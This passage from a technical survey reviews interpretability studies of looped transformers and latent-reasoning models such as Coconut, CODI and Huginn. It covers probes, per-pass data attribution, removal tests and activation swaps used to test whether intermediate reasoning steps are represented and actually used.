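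Training also affects when an intermediate result becomes readable. In *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) trained models to memorise biographies and measured how well a decoder could predict each fact after each pass. In models with eight passes, the decoder's score reached 95% of its final value about 48% of the way through the loop when the model had memorised 20,000 people, and 84% of the way through when it had memorised 100,000. When they trained the model to predict the fact after every pass, with a separate readout for each pass, the facts were almost fully readable after the first. Developers may therefore be able to train for readable intermediate states, although this experiment covered only single facts, not multi-step reasoning.

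### Tracing each pass to training examples

Another method asks which training examples shaped each pass. It builds on TracIn, which estimates the influence of a training example z on a test example z′ by how well their gradients agree:

influence(z, z′) = Σ_k η_k · ∇ℓ(z) · ∇ℓ(z′)

Here ℓ is the model's error, and the sum runs over saved versions of the model, each weighted by its learning rate η_k. A positive score means that training on z tended to reduce the error on z′. In a looped model, every pass uses the same weights, so the gradient for z′ is the sum of the parts from each pass. *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* by Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues (2026) multiplies the gradient for z by each part to get a score for each pass. These scores add up to the TracIn score for the looped block. If an example has an influence of +0.4 on an early pass and −0.4 on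 a late one, the TracIn score is zero, but the per-pass scores show both effects.

Kaissis and colleagues used the method on a model that determines whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. On the input 0101…, the influence scores and the hidden state both cycled with a period of four passes. The running parity of this input is 0, 1, 1, 0, repeating, so a model that handles one digit per pass should show this four-pass cycle. The researchers grouped the hidden states into four clusters and replaced the model's readout with a table assigning a parity to each cluster. The table was right on every held-out alternating string and on about 93% of the ordinary 40-digit test strings.

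Their largest experiment used a looped chat model with 328 million parameters. On mathematics problems, the influence grew roughly geometrically from pass to pass, with at least half of it usually in the last pass, whatever the total number of passes. They suggest that the model has an internal counter that tracks its progress through the loop. But the scalar model shows the same pattern without a counter, because its loop shrinks the effect of early passes. If a is 0.5 and the input is the same on every pass, the last pass accounts for about half of the gradient for b, the one before it for a quarter, and so on, whether there are 8 passes or 16.

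The method can suggest where to look, as it did for parity, but it doesn't reveal what the model computes in a pass. Kaissis and colleagues also note that a high score doesn't establish what would happen if someone removed the training example.

### Little sign of steps in Huginn

The evidence from Huginn, a general-purpose language model, is less encouraging. Lu and colleagues ran it with 16 passes and told it to give only the final answer to sums with three one-digit numbers. It got 19% of 2,000 questions right. They then selected 67 correctly answered questions in which the intermediate and final results were different single digits, and tracked how highly the decoders ranked each result.

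Huginn's intermediate result and final answer rose in rank together within the first few passes, and the final answer generally ranked higher. In most cases this order reversed around the sixth pass, which Lu and colleagues leave unexplained. If Huginn had worked step by step, the intermediate result should have risen to the top first. More passes also improved accuracy very little. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it rose from 3.1% with 4 passes to 4.9% with 32 and then stopped improving. When Huginn wrote out its reasoning, it scored 24.9%, or 38.1% with more lenient marking.

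These results show that Huginn's loop is a poor substitute for written reasoning, but they don't rule out intermediate steps in the loop, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. A sum like 2·3 + 1 needs only two operations, and Sesodia and colleagues' model with four passes fitted several operations into one pass. Lu and colleagues also didn't train probes. In Sesodia and colleagues' models, the logit lens tracked every step in only one training run for each number of passes, while probes did so in most runs on short questions. Huginn's training may also matter, since the number of passes varied and the gradients covered only the last eight.

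### Thoughts that a model doesn't need

Researchers can check whether the latent steps in Coconut and CODI matter by leaving them out. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) trained both designs, starting from GPT-2 Small and from a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Each model normally produced six latent steps before answering. On two sets of logic puzzles, removing all six almost never changed the answer. This undermines an earlier interpretation that Coconut's latent steps search several routes through such puzzles at once. By contrast, models that wrote out their reasoning needed 47% to 98% of their steps before the answer became stable.

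On arithmetic problems the thoughts did matter, and they were often readable. Dilgren and Wiegreffe took the ten words that the output layer ranked highest for each thought and searched them for a complete known solution, also allowing numbers from the question as inputs to a step. They found a solution for 65% to 93% of correctly answered problems and for 24% to 36% of wrongly answered ones. The same search found random solutions from other problems only 2% to 8% of the time, so chance matches alone don't explain these rates.

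Dilgren and Wiegreffe also tried to decode solutions without knowing them in advance. They guessed which calculation a thought contained, changed one of the numbers in the question and checked whether the decoded result changed to match. For the GPT-2 version of Coconut, this produced a full solution for 67% of correct answers when every step had to pass three such checks, and for 93% when one was enough. But changing the question changes everything the model computes from it, including any thoughts that don't contribute to the answer, so they describe their evidence as correlational.

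Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, show why the distinction matters. They compared Coconut and CODI with a model that has the same training schedule as Coconut but replaces the thoughts with fixed "pause" tokens, so it passes nothing from one thought to the next. The table gives its accuracy and that of the two latent reasoning models, all based on GPT-2, with and without the thoughts:

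| Model | Logic puzzles | Thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Pause tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

On logic puzzles, the pause model showed the same pattern that others had taken as evidence that Coconut's thoughts carry out a search. On arithmetic, correct intermediate results could be decoded more often from its pause positions than from CODI's thoughts, yet it solved far fewer problems, so ranking the two models by their decoded results would have put the weaker one first.

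Removal tests can also mislead, because a model may use a component and still work without it, as the hybrid models did with some of their linear attention layers. Aswal and colleagues therefore also ran the models on a different question and restored activations from the original one. Restoring the thoughts did nothing to bring back the original answer on logic puzzles, but on arithmetic, restoring all of them together brought back much of it in Coconut and CODI.

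### A sudden commitment to an answer

In some looped models, the right answer appears abruptly, which can look like a moment of decision. Lam-Muir (2026), in *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, studied this in a 30-million-parameter looped model that answers questions by chaining up to ten stored facts. The right answer first ranked top on pass 1 for one-fact questions and on pass 4 for ten-fact questions. On that pass, the top answer's lead over the runner-up typically jumped by 5.8 to 8.0 logits, multiplying the odds between them at least 300-fold.

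The hidden state changed much less abruptly. Its direction, measured in the normalised form that the output layer receives, changed only about 1.5 times as much on that pass as on earlier ones. Afterwards, the state mostly grew in length without changing direction, and length does not affect the output layer. Lam-Muir concludes that the commitment arises at the readout, where a state that the model has silently built up becomes a definite answer. The intermediate facts never ranked highly enough at the output layer to meet the study's detection criterion.

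That last finding depends on which positions are examined and by what method. Massoli and colleagues examined a released model whose published recipe Lam-Muir had followed. They trained probes at the positions of the relations in the question, such as "employer" or "city", and found the intermediate entities there in the right order. The steps could therefore be read in a model of this kind, though not through the output layer at the answer position. Lam-Muir acknowledges not testing whether the model uses the sudden commitment for anything.

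### Swapping the intermediate value

The dispute keeps returning to one difficulty: a decoder can find an intermediate result that plays no part in the answer. A model might compute 2·3 + 1 directly from the question and also happen to represent the 6. A swap can tell the difference. Suppose a researcher takes the state that represents 8 from the problem 4·2 + 5 and puts it into the run on 2·3 + 1:

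| Answer after the swap | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| 9 | The model uses the intermediate value, because it added its own 1 to the inserted 8 |
| 7 | The inserted value had no effect on the answer |
| 13 | The inserted state already contained the other problem's answer |

Massoli and colleagues ran the most careful swap of this kind on questions with ten stored facts and six passes. They replaced only the part of the state that their probe reads:

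h′ = h + P(h_donor − h)

Here P keeps the directions that distinguish entities and discards the rest. For example, if only the first number in the state matters to the probe, swapping (8, 5) into (6, 2) gives (8, 2). After swaps on passes 2 to 5, the model gave the answer that followed from the new entity in 79% to 97% of cases. Swaps of the same size along random directions led to that answer 68 to 82 percentage points less often. When the new state represented the same entity, reached through different facts, the model kept its original answer more than 99.5% of the time.

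These swaps also help explain the sudden commitment, because they show that the intermediate states had determined the answer before it appeared at the output layer. After a swap on one of the first four passes, the new answer almost never appeared before the fifth pass, but it appeared on the fifth in 77% to 98% of cases.

However, the two questions in each swap shared all their remaining steps, so the expected answer was also the other question's own answer. In the example, the test couldn't separate 9 from 13. The delay until the fifth pass makes it unlikely that the inserted state contained a finished answer, but a swap between questions with different remaining steps would settle the matter. Sesodia and colleagues tried such a test by copying a state between two different circles of nodes. The model should have continued along its own circle from the inserted node, but it did so in only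 one of five training runs. When both questions used the same circle, the model always gave the other question's answer if the swap came late enough. The copied states may therefore carry more than the current node.

Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, had more success with a looped model that follows relations between entities. They inserted an entity from another question at the position where the model reads out its answer, and the model applied the next relation in the original question to that entity. This worked even for steps beyond the length of the longest training questions.

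The same study shows that an intermediate result can be present but no longer usable. The model selects relations from the question one at a time, and its internal representation of each relation changes after use. When the researchers replaced a relation's state with its "used" version just before the model needed it, the share of correct steps fell to 9.4%. Adding back the average difference between "ready" and "used" states raised the share to 93.8%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. A swap made too late could therefore fail even though the model had used the value earlier.

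A swap can also fail because the answer doesn't depend on that step. Liang and colleagues found that looped models sometimes reach correct answers on long problems through shortcuts, without representing every intermediate state. One of their tasks repeatedly replaces s with the remainder of s·x + 1 after division by a fixed number. If x is 0, the result is 1 whatever came before, so a model could ignore the earlier steps and still be correct. Before running a swap, the researcher therefore has to work out which answer it should produce.

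All the successful swaps in looped models so far come from small models on synthetic tasks. Lu and colleagues left activation patching in Huginn to future work, and their 67 sums would be a natural place to start. A researcher could train probes for the intermediate digit at every layer, swap that digit between sums with different last steps, and check whether the answer is 7, 9 or 13. The controls would be Massoli and colleagues' random directions and same-value swaps, and an untrained copy of Huginn to show how much the probes can find in a model that has learned nothing. The swaps would have to cover each of the four looped layers, not just the end of each pass, because the model might use the digit within a single pass.
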